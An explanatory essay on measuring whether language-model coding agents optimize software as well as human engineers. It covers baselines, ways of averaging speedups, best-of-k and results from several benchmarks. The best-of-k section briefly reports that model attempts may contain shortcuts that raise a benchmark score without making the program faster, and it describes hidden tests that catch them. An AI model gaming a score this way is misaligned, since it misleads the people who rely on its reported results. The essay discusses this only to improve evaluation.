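# Do language models improve software as well as human engineers? How to measure the comparison

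## What is compared, and how the score is computed

Software optimization means changing a program so that it does the same job better, usually faster. Engineers have always done this by hand. They measure where a program spends its time, replace a slow method with a faster one, check that the results still agree, and measure again. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, can also write and rewrite code, and several research groups and companies have built programs that use them to carry out all of these steps.

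People who ask whether language models improve software as well as a skilled engineer usually want to know how many of the known algorithms a model can use and how soon it finds a good solution. To answer either question, we must first define what counts as a solution, choose which engineer to compare the model with, and decide how to combine results from many tasks into one score. The way results are combined can determine whether the model or the engineer scores higher.

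### The improver

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, gave a compact notation for a program of this sort, which they call an improver:

s' = I(u, s, L)

Here s is the existing solution, usually a program's source code, and L is the language model. The utility u consists of a function that scores solutions, with higher numbers for better ones, and a description of that function that the model can read. The improver I uses all three to return a new solution s', ideally with u(s') much larger than u(s).

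For example, a shop might run a function every night that attaches a customer's address to each order. For each of 20,000 orders, the function reads through a list of 20,000 customers. It makes up to 400 million comparisons and takes 40 seconds. The utility runs a rewritten function on last month's orders and compares its output with the old version's. It returns zero if any line differs, and otherwise returns the old runtime divided by the new one. The improver sends the code and a description of this test to the model and requests five rewrites. Two get an address wrong and score zero. One takes 38 seconds and another takes 12. The fifth first builds a hash table, which finds an entry by its key without reading through the others, and finishes in half a second. The improver returns this version, which scores 80.

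The starting improver of Zelikman and colleagues works this way. It prompts the model for several candidates and keeps the one with the highest utility. They also limit how many times an improver may call the model and the utility function. This limit is a budget, which could also be set in hours or dollars.

Most current systems are agents, language models that edit, run and test code by themselves over many steps. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and budget. An agent in its harness still counts as an improver in the formula, and any score measures the agent and harness together. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its own ranking of 16 agents, some of which ran in different harnesses.

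The comparison is possible because a human engineer can take the model's place, receiving s and u and returning s'. Its weakness is that u contains only what somebody thought to include. The shop's test, for example, covers the addresses and the clock, but not memory use or whether a colleague could still follow the code next year.

### Which human, and under what conditions

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ so much in training, experience and access to tools. That seems right, and the baselines in use support it.

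*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing models with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. That may be sensible for general reasoning, but the baseline would be near zero for making a numerical library run faster, since most such adults have never written a program. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organization METR, instead used skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Benchmarks that draw on a project's history compare the model with the developer who made the original optimization, who may have known that code for years. Contest champions and teams are more demanding baselines still, and a team's fastest routine can combine the work of several specialists.

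One way to make the comparison more precise is to express it as a percentile. Morris and colleagues proposed a scale, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, that rates a system as competent from the 50th percentile of skilled adults, expert from the 90th, virtuoso from the 99th, and superhuman if it outperforms everyone. The thresholds are exact, but the population of "skilled adults" is loosely defined. An engineer at the 90th percentile of all working programmers is very different from one at the 90th percentile of people who tune code for a living.

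The result of a comparison can depend heavily on which humans are chosen, as a study in a neighboring field shows. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compared agents with the strongest human performers from an earlier study at reverse engineering, which is working out what a program does without its source code. On one program the frontier agents averaged 5.20 points for understanding against 6.70 for these top humans, and on another 5.07 against 5.50. The gap on the first program was enough to rule out a claim of human-level understanding across both. Average reverse engineers would have been easier to match, so the same agent scores might have led to a different conclusion.

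The comparison also depends on which tools the human experts can use. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments. Its human experts had the same AI coder, computing resources and time limit as the systems under test, but they could not use AI to design the experiments or interpret the results. This isolates judgment, but it also means that the experts' results are not a human-only baseline, which would come from engineers who do the task without AI help. Whether a model matches an engineer and whether it matches an engineer who can use the model are both fair questions, and an employer in 2026 probably cares more about the second.

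Time, money and motivation also belong on the list. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge in AI models, requires evaluators who include a human baseline to state at least how long people had and what resources they could use. In software too, if people had too little time, poor tools or no incentive to try hard, the baseline is too low and the model looks better than it is. Even an experienced engineer would set a low baseline if given only thirty minutes in an unfamiliar codebase.

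Finally, judges can score the same code on whether it is correct, how fast it runs, or whether others can maintain it, and the choice can change which system ranks higher. In Liu and colleagues' results, the agent built on GPT-6.1 Terra produced correct programs on all 32 tasks and the one built on Kimi K3 on only 28, but the Kimi K3 agent saved more runtime, 42.5% compared with 37.9%. That benchmark did not score maintainability, and few benchmarks of this kind do.

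### Breadth and speed of solution

Breadth is the range of known algorithms and techniques that an engineer or a model can recognize as fitting a problem and implement correctly. A model that can describe forty graph algorithms but never recognizes that a slow loop is a graph problem has little breadth in this sense.

Speed of solution is the time taken to reach a solution of a given quality. It differs from speedup, which concerns how fast the finished program runs. For example, an engineer may need three weeks to write a program that runs in a millisecond.

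A system can have either ability without the other. One system might reach a decent result in ten minutes on almost any task by trying the same few tricks (caching results, running loops in parallel, changing compiler settings) but never find the uncommon algorithm that a specialist would have used. Another might be able to describe that algorithm and many others, but still not have a version that compiles after a day of work. A test of breadth therefore needs many tasks that require different techniques, with generous time limits. A test of speed needs to set a fixed target and time how long both the system and the human engineers take to reach it. A benchmark that reports only how fast the final programs run gives some evidence about both abilities but doesn't properly test either.

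There is evidence that choosing the right type of optimization is not enough to make a program fast. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, examined 66 optimization tasks on which none of ten publicly released AI submissions had matched the human expert. For each task, they compared the broad type of optimization in the best AI solution with the expert's. The types matched in 32 tasks, but in half of those the AI solution reached less than 90% of the expert's speedup. In 11 other tasks, the AI solution used a different type and reached at least 90%. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents often find a useful idea but do not apply it widely or carefully enough. I would not rely heavily on this as evidence about breadth, because the types are coarse. Two solutions can both fall under "algorithm" and use entirely different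 algorithms.

### Speedup, and five ways to combine it

Speedup is the old runtime divided by the new runtime on the same workload. A program that took 60 seconds and now takes 20 has a speedup of 3, written 3x. Speedup depends on how well the original code was optimized as much as on the engineer's skill, so 1.1x on code that experts have already tuned can be harder to achieve than 10x on careless code.

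A comparison that covers several tasks needs a way to combine the results into one score. Suppose a human and a model each improve the same three programs, A, B and C. The human reaches 2x on A, 4x on B and 10x on C. The model reaches 3x, 1.2x and 30x.

The arithmetic mean adds the speedups and divides by their number. The human gets (2 + 4 + 10) / 3 = 5.3 and the model (3 + 1.2 + 30) / 3 = 11.4.

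The geometric mean of n values is the nth root of their product, here the cube root. The products are 80 for the human and 108 for the model, so their scores are 4.3 and 4.8.

The harmonic mean divides the number of tasks by the sum of the reciprocals. For the human that is 3 / (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/10) = 3 / 0.85 = 3.5. For the model it is 3 / (1/3 + 1/1.2 + 1/30) = 3 / 1.2 = 2.5.

The share of runtime saved on one task is 1 - 1/speedup. The human saves 50%, 75% and 90% on the three tasks, a mean of 72%. The model saves 67%, 17% and 97%, a mean of 60%.

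The share of tasks matched is the fraction of tasks on which the model's program is about as fast as the human's or faster. The model's program is faster on A and C and much slower on B, so the share is two thirds.

| Measure | Human | Model | Ahead | The practical question behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.3 | 11.4 | Model | If each program gets its own machine for a night, how many more runs are done by morning? |
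| Geometric mean | 4.3 | 4.8 | Model | By what factor does a typical program get faster, if every doubling counts the same? |
| Harmonic mean | 3.5 | 2.5 | Human | How much sooner is a batch of all three programs done? |
| Mean runtime saved | 72% | 60% | Human | What share of the computing bill disappears? |
| Tasks matched | – | 2 of 3 | Model | How often could the model's version stand in for the expert's? |

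For the question about total runs, we assume that all three programs previously completed the same number of runs per night. For the questions about the batch and the bill, we assume that all three took equally long.

Every row uses the same programs, and the arithmetic is correct in each. Most of the disagreement comes from program B. If each program originally took an hour, the human's versions take 30, 15 and 6 minutes, or 51 in total, and the model's take 20, 50 and 2, or 72 in total. The model's 30x speedup on C saves only 4 minutes more than the human's 10x, while its version of B takes 35 minutes longer than the human's. The 30x dominates the arithmetic mean of the speedups but has little effect on the harmonic mean, because even the human's version of C takes only 6 minutes.

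*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) calculates how strongly each mean reacts to such outliers. If one program becomes ten times faster and a second doesn't change, the arithmetic mean of their speedups is 5.5x, while the harmonic mean is only 1.8x.

Two of the five measures, the mean runtime saved and the harmonic mean of the speedups, are equivalent. As Liu and colleagues point out, the harmonic mean equals 1 / (1 - mean runtime saved) if failed or slower programs count as 1x. The human's 72% and 3.5x are therefore the same result in different units, and the two measures will always rank competitors the same way. Treating their agreement as confirmation would count one result twice.

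Computer scientists have argued over these means for forty years, mostly about how to compare machines. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for results that have been normalized (divided by the result of a reference machine). Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, objected that the ultimate measure is the time a computer needs for a given amount of work. In his example, three computers run two programs in total times of 1,001, 110 and 40 seconds. The arithmetic mean of their calculation rates ranks the slowest computer first, with a score ten times that of the fastest. The geometric mean gives the same score to the computers that took 1,001 and 110 seconds. Only the harmonic mean of the rates ranks the computers by total time. Smith grants that the geometric mean gives the same ranking whichever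 machine serves as the reference, but he still considers it wrong.

Nematallah disagrees with Smith about benchmark suites. Smith assumes that one user runs the programs one after another and waits for the last. A suite is usually a sample of programs, and a long running time does not make a program more important. If the same relative gain should count equally on every program, the geometric mean is the right score.

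I think both are right, but for different users. A company that knows which programs it runs every night should add up the hours. Someone measuring an engineer's skill has no reason to give long-running programs extra weight.

The total-time argument for the harmonic mean applies to actual running times. Speedups are normalized figures, and Smith explicitly warned against normalizing each program before taking the average. The harmonic mean of speedups agrees with total time only if all the programs originally took equally long. If C had originally taken ten hours instead of one, the human's three programs would need 30, 15 and 60 minutes (105 in total), and the model's would need 20, 50 and 20 (90 in total). The model would then be ahead on total time, although the speedups would be unchanged. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques*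 (2009) rejects all three plain means as a fair overall speedup, using the example of one program that runs for three days and another that runs for three seconds. On this view, the tasks need weights, which somebody has to choose.

### Reference points, failures and extreme results

Many benchmarks compare the model's program directly with an expert reference, the human-made solution to the same task, instead of measuring each side's speedup against the old program as above. On A, B and C, the model's programs run 1.5, 0.3 and 3 times as fast as the human's. The arithmetic mean of these ratios is 1.6, so the model's code appears to be 60% faster. But if the ratios are inverted to compare the human's speed with the model's, their arithmetic mean is 1.44, and the human's code appears to be 44% faster. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction because it is 1.11 in one direction and the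 exact reciprocal, 0.90, in the other.

*Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) uses the geometric mean for this reason, in a setting where the human solution was one of several and not necessarily the fastest. It notes that studies with a fixed expert reference tend to use the harmonic mean. In the example, the harmonic mean is 0.69, which again puts the human ahead.

Changing the reference can also change how agents rank. Liu and colleagues rescored runs from an earlier version of their benchmark against the best speedup any agent had reached on each task, instead of against the starting program. The top two agents then swapped places under the harmonic mean.

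Means mislead most when some speedups are extreme. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from experts' past optimizations, gives the example of a program that becomes ten times slower on one test and a thousand times faster on another. The geometric mean is 10x, which suggests a large improvement, while the harmonic mean is 0.2x. Shetty, Jain and colleagues saw agents produce lopsided changes like this and chose the harmonic mean to combine the tests within a task. The harmonic mean can still hide a slowdown, however. Liu and colleagues note that it is about 1.5x for speedups of 0.75x and 1000x. If no test may get slower, the benchmark needs a separate rule.

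Taking the harmonic mean across tasks creates the opposite problem, because very low ratios have very large reciprocals and so weigh heavily in the score. Chen and colleagues examined SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks whose score is the harmonic mean of the model's speedup divided by the expert's. For the eight submissions they studied, the worst ten tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in the final score.

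The score also depends on how wrong answers are treated. If the model's version of B had been incorrect, one could score it as 1x, because the team would keep the old code, and the model's harmonic mean would fall from 2.5 to 2.2. If the failure were scored as zero, the harmonic mean of the whole set would be zero.

The share of tasks matched weights every task equally, so a few extreme values can't dominate the score. Shetty and colleagues count a task as a success if the model's program is correct and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speed. This count doesn't distinguish near misses from large ones. If the human reached 4x on B, a model that reached 3.7x would fail just as one that reached 1.2x would. I still think this count is the most natural place to start when asking whether a model can do an engineer's job, provided that a second figure shows how large the shortfalls are.

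This also happens with real results. In the main results of Liu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is first on mean runtime saved, with 67.4% against 59.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 is first on the geometric mean, with 3.94x against 3.83x. (The provider's safety system had stopped three of the Opus runs, which counted as failures.) Chen and colleagues compared eight submissions shared by GSO and SWE-fficiency, and found that the two benchmarks ranked 9 of the 28 pairs differently. When they scored both benchmarks by GSO's rule, that number fell to 6. So the scoring rule explains part of the difference, and the tasks and the results on them explain the rest.

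### Best-of-k

A language model gives a different answer each time, and it can try again cheaply. This raises the question of which attempt to score.

For results that are simply right or wrong, the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard estimate. Make K attempts, more than k, and count the M successes. Then

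pass@k = 1 - C(K - M, k) / C(K, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of k attempts misses every success. If 2 of 10 attempts succeed, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 - 56/252, or 78%.

Speedups vary by degree, so the counterpart is best-of-k, the expected score of the best of k attempts. *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* (2024) introduced such a measure for program efficiency. Suppose three attempts at one task give speedups of 1.2x, 2x and 6x. Best-of-1 is their average, 3.1x. The better results in the three possible pairs are 2x, 6x and 6x, so best-of-2 is the average of those, 4.7x. Best-of-3 is 6x. The score never falls as k grows, so it means little unless k is reported with it.

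Whether it is fair to give the model ten tries depends on what the tries cost and who picks the winner. With a good utility, picking is easy, because one can run all ten programs and keep the fastest correct one. But the top score may also reflect luck or cheating. Liu and colleagues measured one optimized program whose total runtime varied between rounds with a standard deviation of about 15% of the mean. The best of ten such noisy timings will tend to overstate the chosen program's speed. More attempts also make it more likely that at least one contains a shortcut, a change that raises the measured score without doing the required computation faster. The remedy is to time the chosen program again and check it with a hidden test, which the model did not see during the attempt.

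The human result is often a best-of-k too, with k left unstated. *TasteVal* does report that at least two experts attempted each task and that the best result became the baseline. The winner of a programming contest is the best of all the entrants, perhaps thousands, so comparing one run of a model with that winner sets a best-of-1 against a best-of-thousands. Conversely, a benchmark that allows a model ten attempts at matching one developer's patch favors the model. Either arrangement is defensible, but they measure different things, so their results should not be compared directly.

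### Quality against time

A single score also leaves out when the solution was found. A curve can show this by plotting, for every time t, the speedup of the best correct program available so far. The curve stays flat until a faster correct program appears, and it never falls. It tracks the best program because the latest one is often slower than an earlier one. In 31 development histories that Liu and colleagues followed, agents produced 70 pairs of successive correct programs in which the code changed. The newer program was faster in 36 of these pairs, but faster than every earlier correct program in only 26.

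Suppose a model has improved a program 3x after ten minutes, 4x after an hour and 4.5x after eight hours, by which time it has stopped making progress. An engineer given the same task has no improvement after ten minutes, because she is still reading the code, and 1.5x after an hour. Then she sees that the whole data layout is wrong and rebuilds it, and after eight hours she has 6x. She overtakes the model somewhere between the first hour and the eighth, so the model easily wins if both sides get an hour but loses if they get a working day.

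The same curves also show how long the model and the engineer each take to reach a given level of quality. The model reaches 3x far sooner than the engineer, but only the engineer reaches 5x. A claim that the model is faster therefore has to specify which level of quality it refers to.

The horizontal axis can be dollars instead of hours, and the crossing point may then move or disappear. Eight attempts run in parallel take as long as one but cost eight times as much. The result also depends on how a system divides its budget. Shetty and colleagues gave two models the same 400 steps, either as one long attempt or as eight attempts of 50 steps each. With o4-mini, one long attempt matched the expert on 2.0% of tasks, and the best of eight short attempts did so on 8.8%. Those success rates are out of date, but they show that a model's curve depends on its harness. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*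 (2026) similarly argues that the software repair agent ranked highest on a leaderboard is not necessarily the best one for a given amount of money.

Most benchmarks measure only one point on the model's curve and one on the expert's, and not always after the same amount of time. A patch from a project's history shows how good the expert's solution became, but not whether it took her an afternoon or a month. A model that matches the patch in three hours has therefore matched her result, but we don't know whether it was faster.

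## Which algorithms the models know and use

A program may run ten times faster because its author found a better algorithm, or because the author kept the old algorithm and rewrote it in a faster language. Someone has to read the code to tell which. Evidence about the range of algorithms that models know and use therefore starts with the programs they write.

### An improver that rewrites its own code

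The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), the 2023 project behind the improver notation, gives an early look at such programs. Zelikman and colleagues asked their starting improver to improve its own source code. If I_0 is the starting improver and I_t is the version after t rounds, each round is

I_t = I_(t-1)(û, I_(t-1), L)

The current improver receives its own code as the solution to improve. The utility û runs an improver on a set D of ordinary tasks and averages the scores of the programs it returns:

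û(I) = (1/|D|) × [sum of u(I(u, s, L)) over all tasks (u, s) in D]

In the first experiment, D held five copies of one task, because GPT-4's answers vary from call to call. In this task, a program must learn a hidden rule from labeled strings of ten bits and predict the true labels of new strings. A string's true label depends on whether an unknown subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones, but some of the labels the program learns from are wrong. Zelikman and colleagues chose this task partly because solutions to better-known ones are easier to find online.

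When GPT-4 rewrote the improver, its prompt contained placeholders instead of the task and the solution, so it had to find a better way of searching for programs in general. Over five runs, one to three rounds of rewriting raised the average score on new instances of the task. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the average fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained 3% or more.

The rewritten improvers used several search methods. GPT-4 most often proposed beam search, which keeps a list of the best programs so far and tries to improve each one. It also proposed genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine candidates, and simulated annealing, which accepts some worse candidates early on to escape dead ends, and fewer later. Some versions treated choosing among candidates as a bandit problem, dividing the remaining trials between promising programs and little-tested ones. Others split a program into functions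 and improved them one at a time.

All of these search methods were already in textbooks, but using them to direct a language model was fairly new. The beam search versions resembled Tree of Thoughts, a method published after GPT-4's training data ended. Zelikman and colleagues knew of no earlier system that had used simulated annealing this way.

Many of the proposals could not have worked. Some genetic algorithms changed random characters in a program or spliced the text of two programs together, which almost never produces working code. The sensible versions used the language model to write the mutations.

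Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, produced after four rounds, and ran it unchanged on five other tasks.

| Task | Initial program | Starting improver | Rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT (satisfy a logical formula) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (split a network so that many links cross the split) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
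| String grid distance (a contest problem) | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment (place facilities at low cost) | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

Both improvers called the same GPT-4, so the rise from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT came from the rewritten improver's better search, which found stronger programs that GPT-4 could already write. A test of how many algorithms a model knows will therefore underestimate the model if it uses a poor harness.

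The parity result also shows that GPT-4 could miss a standard method, even with the better improver. When no labels are wrong, Gaussian elimination, the usual way to solve a system of linear equations, solves this task easily, while guessing scores 50%. If each program had either solved the task completely or guessed, a mean of 81.7% would mean that about 63% of the programs solved it. Some programs probably scored in between, so that figure is only a rough estimate.

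Zelikman and colleagues did not believe that the harnesses the model wrote were better than those experts had built by hand. STOP is stronger evidence that a 2023 model could propose and code various known search methods than that the model could compete with a specialist in them.

### Naming, recognizing, implementing and inventing

Breadth of algorithmic knowledge consists of recognizing when an algorithm fits a problem and implementing it correctly. Naming an algorithm is easier than either, and inventing one that nobody has published is a separate ability.

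A contest problem in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a benchmark by Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), shows how much these abilities can differ. The program receives two strings of zeros and ones, S and the shorter T, and must find the smallest number of bits to flip in T so that it appears somewhere in S. The obvious solution compares T with S at every possible position and counts the mismatches. If S has a million bits and T has half a million, that takes about 250 billion comparisons, and the time limit is three seconds.

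The solution that Zheng and colleagues describe uses the fast Fourier transform (FFT), a decades-old standard tool of signal processing. Many programmers could name it, but few would think of it here, because the problem doesn't mention signals or frequencies. For two bits a and b, the expression a(1 - b) + (1 - a)b equals 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The number of mismatches at each position is therefore a sum of products, and the FFT can compute these sums for all positions together. For strings of lengths n and m, the number of steps is roughly proportional to (n + m) log(n + m), which is about 30 million here. The programmer doesn't have to invent an algorithm, but still has to reverse T, line up the positions and keep rounding errors under control.

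In STOP, models sometimes named a real search method but failed to implement it correctly or judge whether it suited the task. GPT-3.5 often named a reasonable method, but its code was too simple or wrong. GPT-4 sometimes wrote genetic algorithms that changed random characters, without recognizing that this version of the technique was hopeless for source code.

The choice of algorithm matters more as the input grows. For n = 100,000 items, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10 billion steps, while one that takes n log₂ n steps needs about 1.7 million, or 6,000 times fewer. At a billion steps per second, the quadratic program takes ten seconds and the other takes less than two milliseconds. An engineer who keeps the quadratic algorithm and tunes its inner loop might make it ten times faster, but it would still take a second.

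An n log n algorithm can be slower than a quadratic one on small inputs. For n = 50, it needs about a ninth as many steps, so if each of its steps takes ten times as long, the quadratic algorithm is faster. To choose the right algorithm, a programmer therefore also needs to know how much data the program will handle, and the code often doesn't contain that information.

### Programs that compete with library functions

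AlgoTune, a benchmark of 154 tasks contributed by domain experts, covers more fields than STOP. According to Epoch AI, which republishes AlgoTune's leaderboard results, the tasks come from mathematics, physics, computer science and machine learning, and include file compression, encryption and convex optimization. For each task, a model edits, runs and profiles its code within a fixed budget, and the harness keeps the fastest version that passes held-out tests. The benchmark then measures that version's speedup over a reference implementation from an established library such as SciPy, a widely used collection of numerical routines. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the speedups.

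The benchmark covers many fields, but its overall score can't distinguish a model that finds better algorithms from one that makes small adjustments everywhere. Suppose a model finds a much better algorithm for 14 tasks, making each 100 times faster, and doesn't speed up the other 140. Its harmonic mean speedup is 154 / (140 + 14/100), or about 1.10x. A model that makes every program 10% faster by removing unneeded checks gets about the same score. The 14 discoveries would be much better evidence that a model knows algorithms from many fields than the 154 small adjustments would be.

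A large speedup on a single task can also be ambiguous, because it may not show whether the model recognized a better algorithm. Suppose a task requires solving 1,000 linear equations whose unknowns can be ordered so that each equation involves only one unknown and its immediate neighbors. A general solver needs several hundred million arithmetic operations, while a method for this special structure needs fewer than 10,000. One model might notice the structure and use the special method. Another might leave out the error handling that a public library needs and compile the rest, which could also beat the reference by a good margin.

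Beating the reference is also different from beating an engineer working on the same task. Library developers write for many users and many kinds of input, whereas a competitor on AlgoTune can specialize. A model that beats the library can exploit this freedom, but a skilled engineer with the same budget might have exploited it further.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *AlgoTune* page, which collects results for 18 models, converts each speedup into a pass if the program is at least as fast as the reference and a fail otherwise. This makes it easy to compare models task by task, but a program that only matches the reference's speed gets the same score as one that uses a far better algorithm.

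### Fixes to real Java programs

In large existing programs, an engineer often has to find out what is slow before choosing a technique. Yi, Gay and Leitner (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Real-Life LLM-Proposed Performance Improvements*, collected 65 developer-written changes that sped up four open-source Java systems. The systems included Apache Kafka, which passes streams of messages between programs, and Presto, which runs database queries.

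Yi and colleagues gave the original code to two models from spring 2025, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for a faster version. One prompt contained only the code and its tests. Others added a short description of the performance problem, the benchmark code that would time the result, or both. Each model tried every prompt three times on every task.

About 62% of the patches compiled and passed the tests. Of the 809 patches that the researchers could time, 64% made the program more than 5% faster, and about a third made it more than 1.5 times as fast. The developers' changes exceeded 1.5x in 27 of the 43 tasks for which at least one model produced a working patch. The developers' advantage was statistically significant against both models under every prompt.

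One of the researchers then read the patches and compared each with the developer's fix. About two thirds addressed the same problem as the developer's fix. Patches that made a change equivalent to the developer's had a median speedup of 2.18x, those that addressed the same problem in a different way had a median of 1.15x, and those that optimized something else had a median of 1.01x.

The study's design favors patches that use the developer's idea, so its results are weak evidence that models succeed only when they find that idea. In every task, a developer had already achieved a gain. Where a task had several benchmarks, Yi and colleagues used the one on which the developer's patch did best. A patch that sped up a different part of the program could easily get no credit.

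Comparing the four prompts shows more about which ability was missing. Without any hint, 67% of the patches optimized something other than what the developer had fixed. With a description of the problem, 56% made a change equivalent to the developer's. The researchers wrote the descriptions to avoid giving away the solution, but the model could still learn from them where to look. The next table gives Gemini's speedups on four of the tasks, from one representative attempt per prompt.

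| What the developer did | Developer | No hint | Description | Benchmark | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a costly intersection (Presto) | 145,169x | 1.03x | 1.03x | 1.03x | 117,654x |
| Treated tiny arrays separately (Presto) | 12.86x | 0.98x | 7.27x | 0.93x | 8.41x |
| Split a lock into several (Kafka) | 1.28x | 1.14x | 1.26x | 8.81x | 1.26x |
| Used a platform-specific method (Kafka) | 1.06x | 2.42x | 1.06x | 2.30x | 1.06x |

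On the first task, the developer achieved an enormous speedup after noticing that the program could often stop early instead of computing a whole intersection. Gemini came close to that speedup when it had both the description and the benchmark, so it was able to write the fix. Under the other prompts it gained only 3%, because it didn't recognize that the program could stop early.

The tiny arrays show why recognition depends on the data. The original function built a hash set to remove duplicates from an array. Hash-based lookup works very well for long lists, such as a shop's 20,000 customers, but for arrays of one or two elements, building the set takes longer than comparing the elements directly. The developer added a shortcut for those arrays and made the code almost 13 times faster. In one attempt, a model that saw only the benchmark used direct comparison instead of the hash set for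 arrays of up to 16 elements and made the code 8 times faster. Another attempt optimized for arrays without duplicates and made the measured case slower.

The description may have held Gemini back in the two Kafka tasks. In one, with only the benchmark, Gemini found a way to avoid taking the lock in some cases and made the program 8.8 times as fast, compared with 1.28 times for the developer's version. With the description, its result was almost the same as the developer's. In the other, Gemini more than doubled the speed by processing data in chunks, but gained only 6% with the description. The descriptions came from the developers' messages and reports, so they probably steered the model toward the developers' solutions. This helped in most tasks, because the developer had found the main problem, but in these two the developers had missed a better option.

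Such cases were rare among the patches that differed from the human fix. Later evidence on agents is less one-sided. On the difficult tasks that Chen and colleagues studied, agents sometimes did nearly as well as the expert using a different type of optimization. Those agents could run and time their code over many steps, while the models in the Java study got only error messages and a few chances to repair a broken patch.

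### Knowledge and observation in contest problems

Problems in programming contests are stated exactly and don't require searching through a large codebase, so the results depend more on whether a contestant recognizes a suitable method and implements it. For LiveCodeBench Pro, Zheng and colleagues collected 584 problems from major contests and had programming olympiad medalists label each one by the techniques it requires. They also grouped the techniques by what makes a problem hard.

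Knowledge-heavy problems, such as the one that needs the FFT, are much easier for a contestant who already knows the right technique or has code prepared. Logic-heavy problems require a long derivation. In one, the program counts the ways to divide up to 200 numbers into groups so that the differences between the largest and smallest number in each group add up to at most 1,000. The standard method, dynamic programming, builds the answer from the answers to smaller versions of the problem. Applied directly, it has to track running totals between about -100,000 and 100,000. If the contestant sorts the numbers and adds up the gaps between neighbors, the total can never fall, so only values from 0 to 1,000 matter, which reduces the work by a factor of about 200.

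Solving an observation-heavy problem depends on noticing something specific to that problem. In one example, two players take turns repainting cells in a row, and the program must determine who wins. A contestant can calculate the values of small positions by brute force and notice that the values eventually repeat every 34 cells. The solution then fits in about twenty lines.

Zheng and colleagues rated the models on the Elo scale of the contest site Codeforces, on which contestants have an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own. In June 2025 the best model, o4-mini-high, was rated 2116, which put it in the top 1.5% of contestants. It solved 83% of the easy problems, 53% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which are rated above 3000.

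The ratings varied widely by technique. The same model performed above grandmaster level, one of the highest titles on Codeforces, in dynamic programming, combinatorics and segment trees (a data structure for answering questions about ranges of values). On greedy and game theory problems, most of the models that Zheng and colleagues compared were rated below 1500. Human contestants were more consistent across techniques. Zheng and colleagues attribute the models' uneven ratings to the training data, which contains the code for well-known techniques word for word but not new observations about a problem.

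The test conditions may have exaggerated this weakness, because the models could not run code while they worked, as human contestants can. This matters a lot for the repainting game, where the easiest way to find the repeating pattern is to compute a table and look at it. With ten attempts per problem, the rating of another version, o4-mini-medium, rose from 1793 to 2334, and three of the five categories that improved most were observation-heavy. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a lucky guess about the answer's form can help solve many of these problems. Their categories are also somewhat loose. Binary search, for example, is observation-heavy in their list of techniques but logic-heavy in their discussion of the results.

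The medalists also compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model's failures included 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in the logic of the implementation. In STOP, GPT-3.5 had shown the opposite pattern, with reasonable ideas and faulty code. Both groups contain the same number of failures, so the comparison shows how the mix of errors differed but not how often each side made them. It suggests that by 2025 a contest model was more likely than a person of similar rating to implement a wrong algorithm correctly.

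These results are now out of date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page rates that model 2887 on LiveCodeBench Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, 2439. The Decoder reports 2393 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the same comparison. By the usual Elo formula, a contestant rated 2116 would solve about 1% of the problems that a contestant rated 2887 solves half the time. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 78.2% of its LiveCodeBench Pro problems with a single solution each. This percentage can't be compared directly with the 2025 ones because the set of problems changes over time.

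An overall rating is only indirect evidence of whether models have caught up on observation-heavy problems. In the 2025 set, 28% of the problems were labeled greedy and 21% were labeled constructive (a constructive problem asks for an object with given properties). A model could hardly reach 2887 overall if it still performed below 1500 on so many problems, so the old weakness must have shrunk a great deal, unless the mix of problems has changed completely.

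### Familiar problems and new ones

A model could still score high in contests because the problems resemble ones in its training data. *BenchEvolver* (2026) offers some evidence on this by using a language model to turn contest problems that leading models already solve reliably into harder variants. The original problems come from LiveCodeBench, an older and generally easier benchmark than LiveCodeBench Pro. Models solved between 27.5% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and 62.6% (GPT-5.5) of the 91 resulting problems in one attempt.

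The variants were meant to be harder, and a person who solved the originals would also do worse on them, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had memorized the originals. The run also limited each call to ten minutes and gave the GPT models only medium reasoning effort. The result does show that reliable success on one set of problems doesn't fully carry over to related problems that require an extra step. Testing whether this weakness is specific to models would require giving people the same pairs of problems and comparing their drop with the models' drop.

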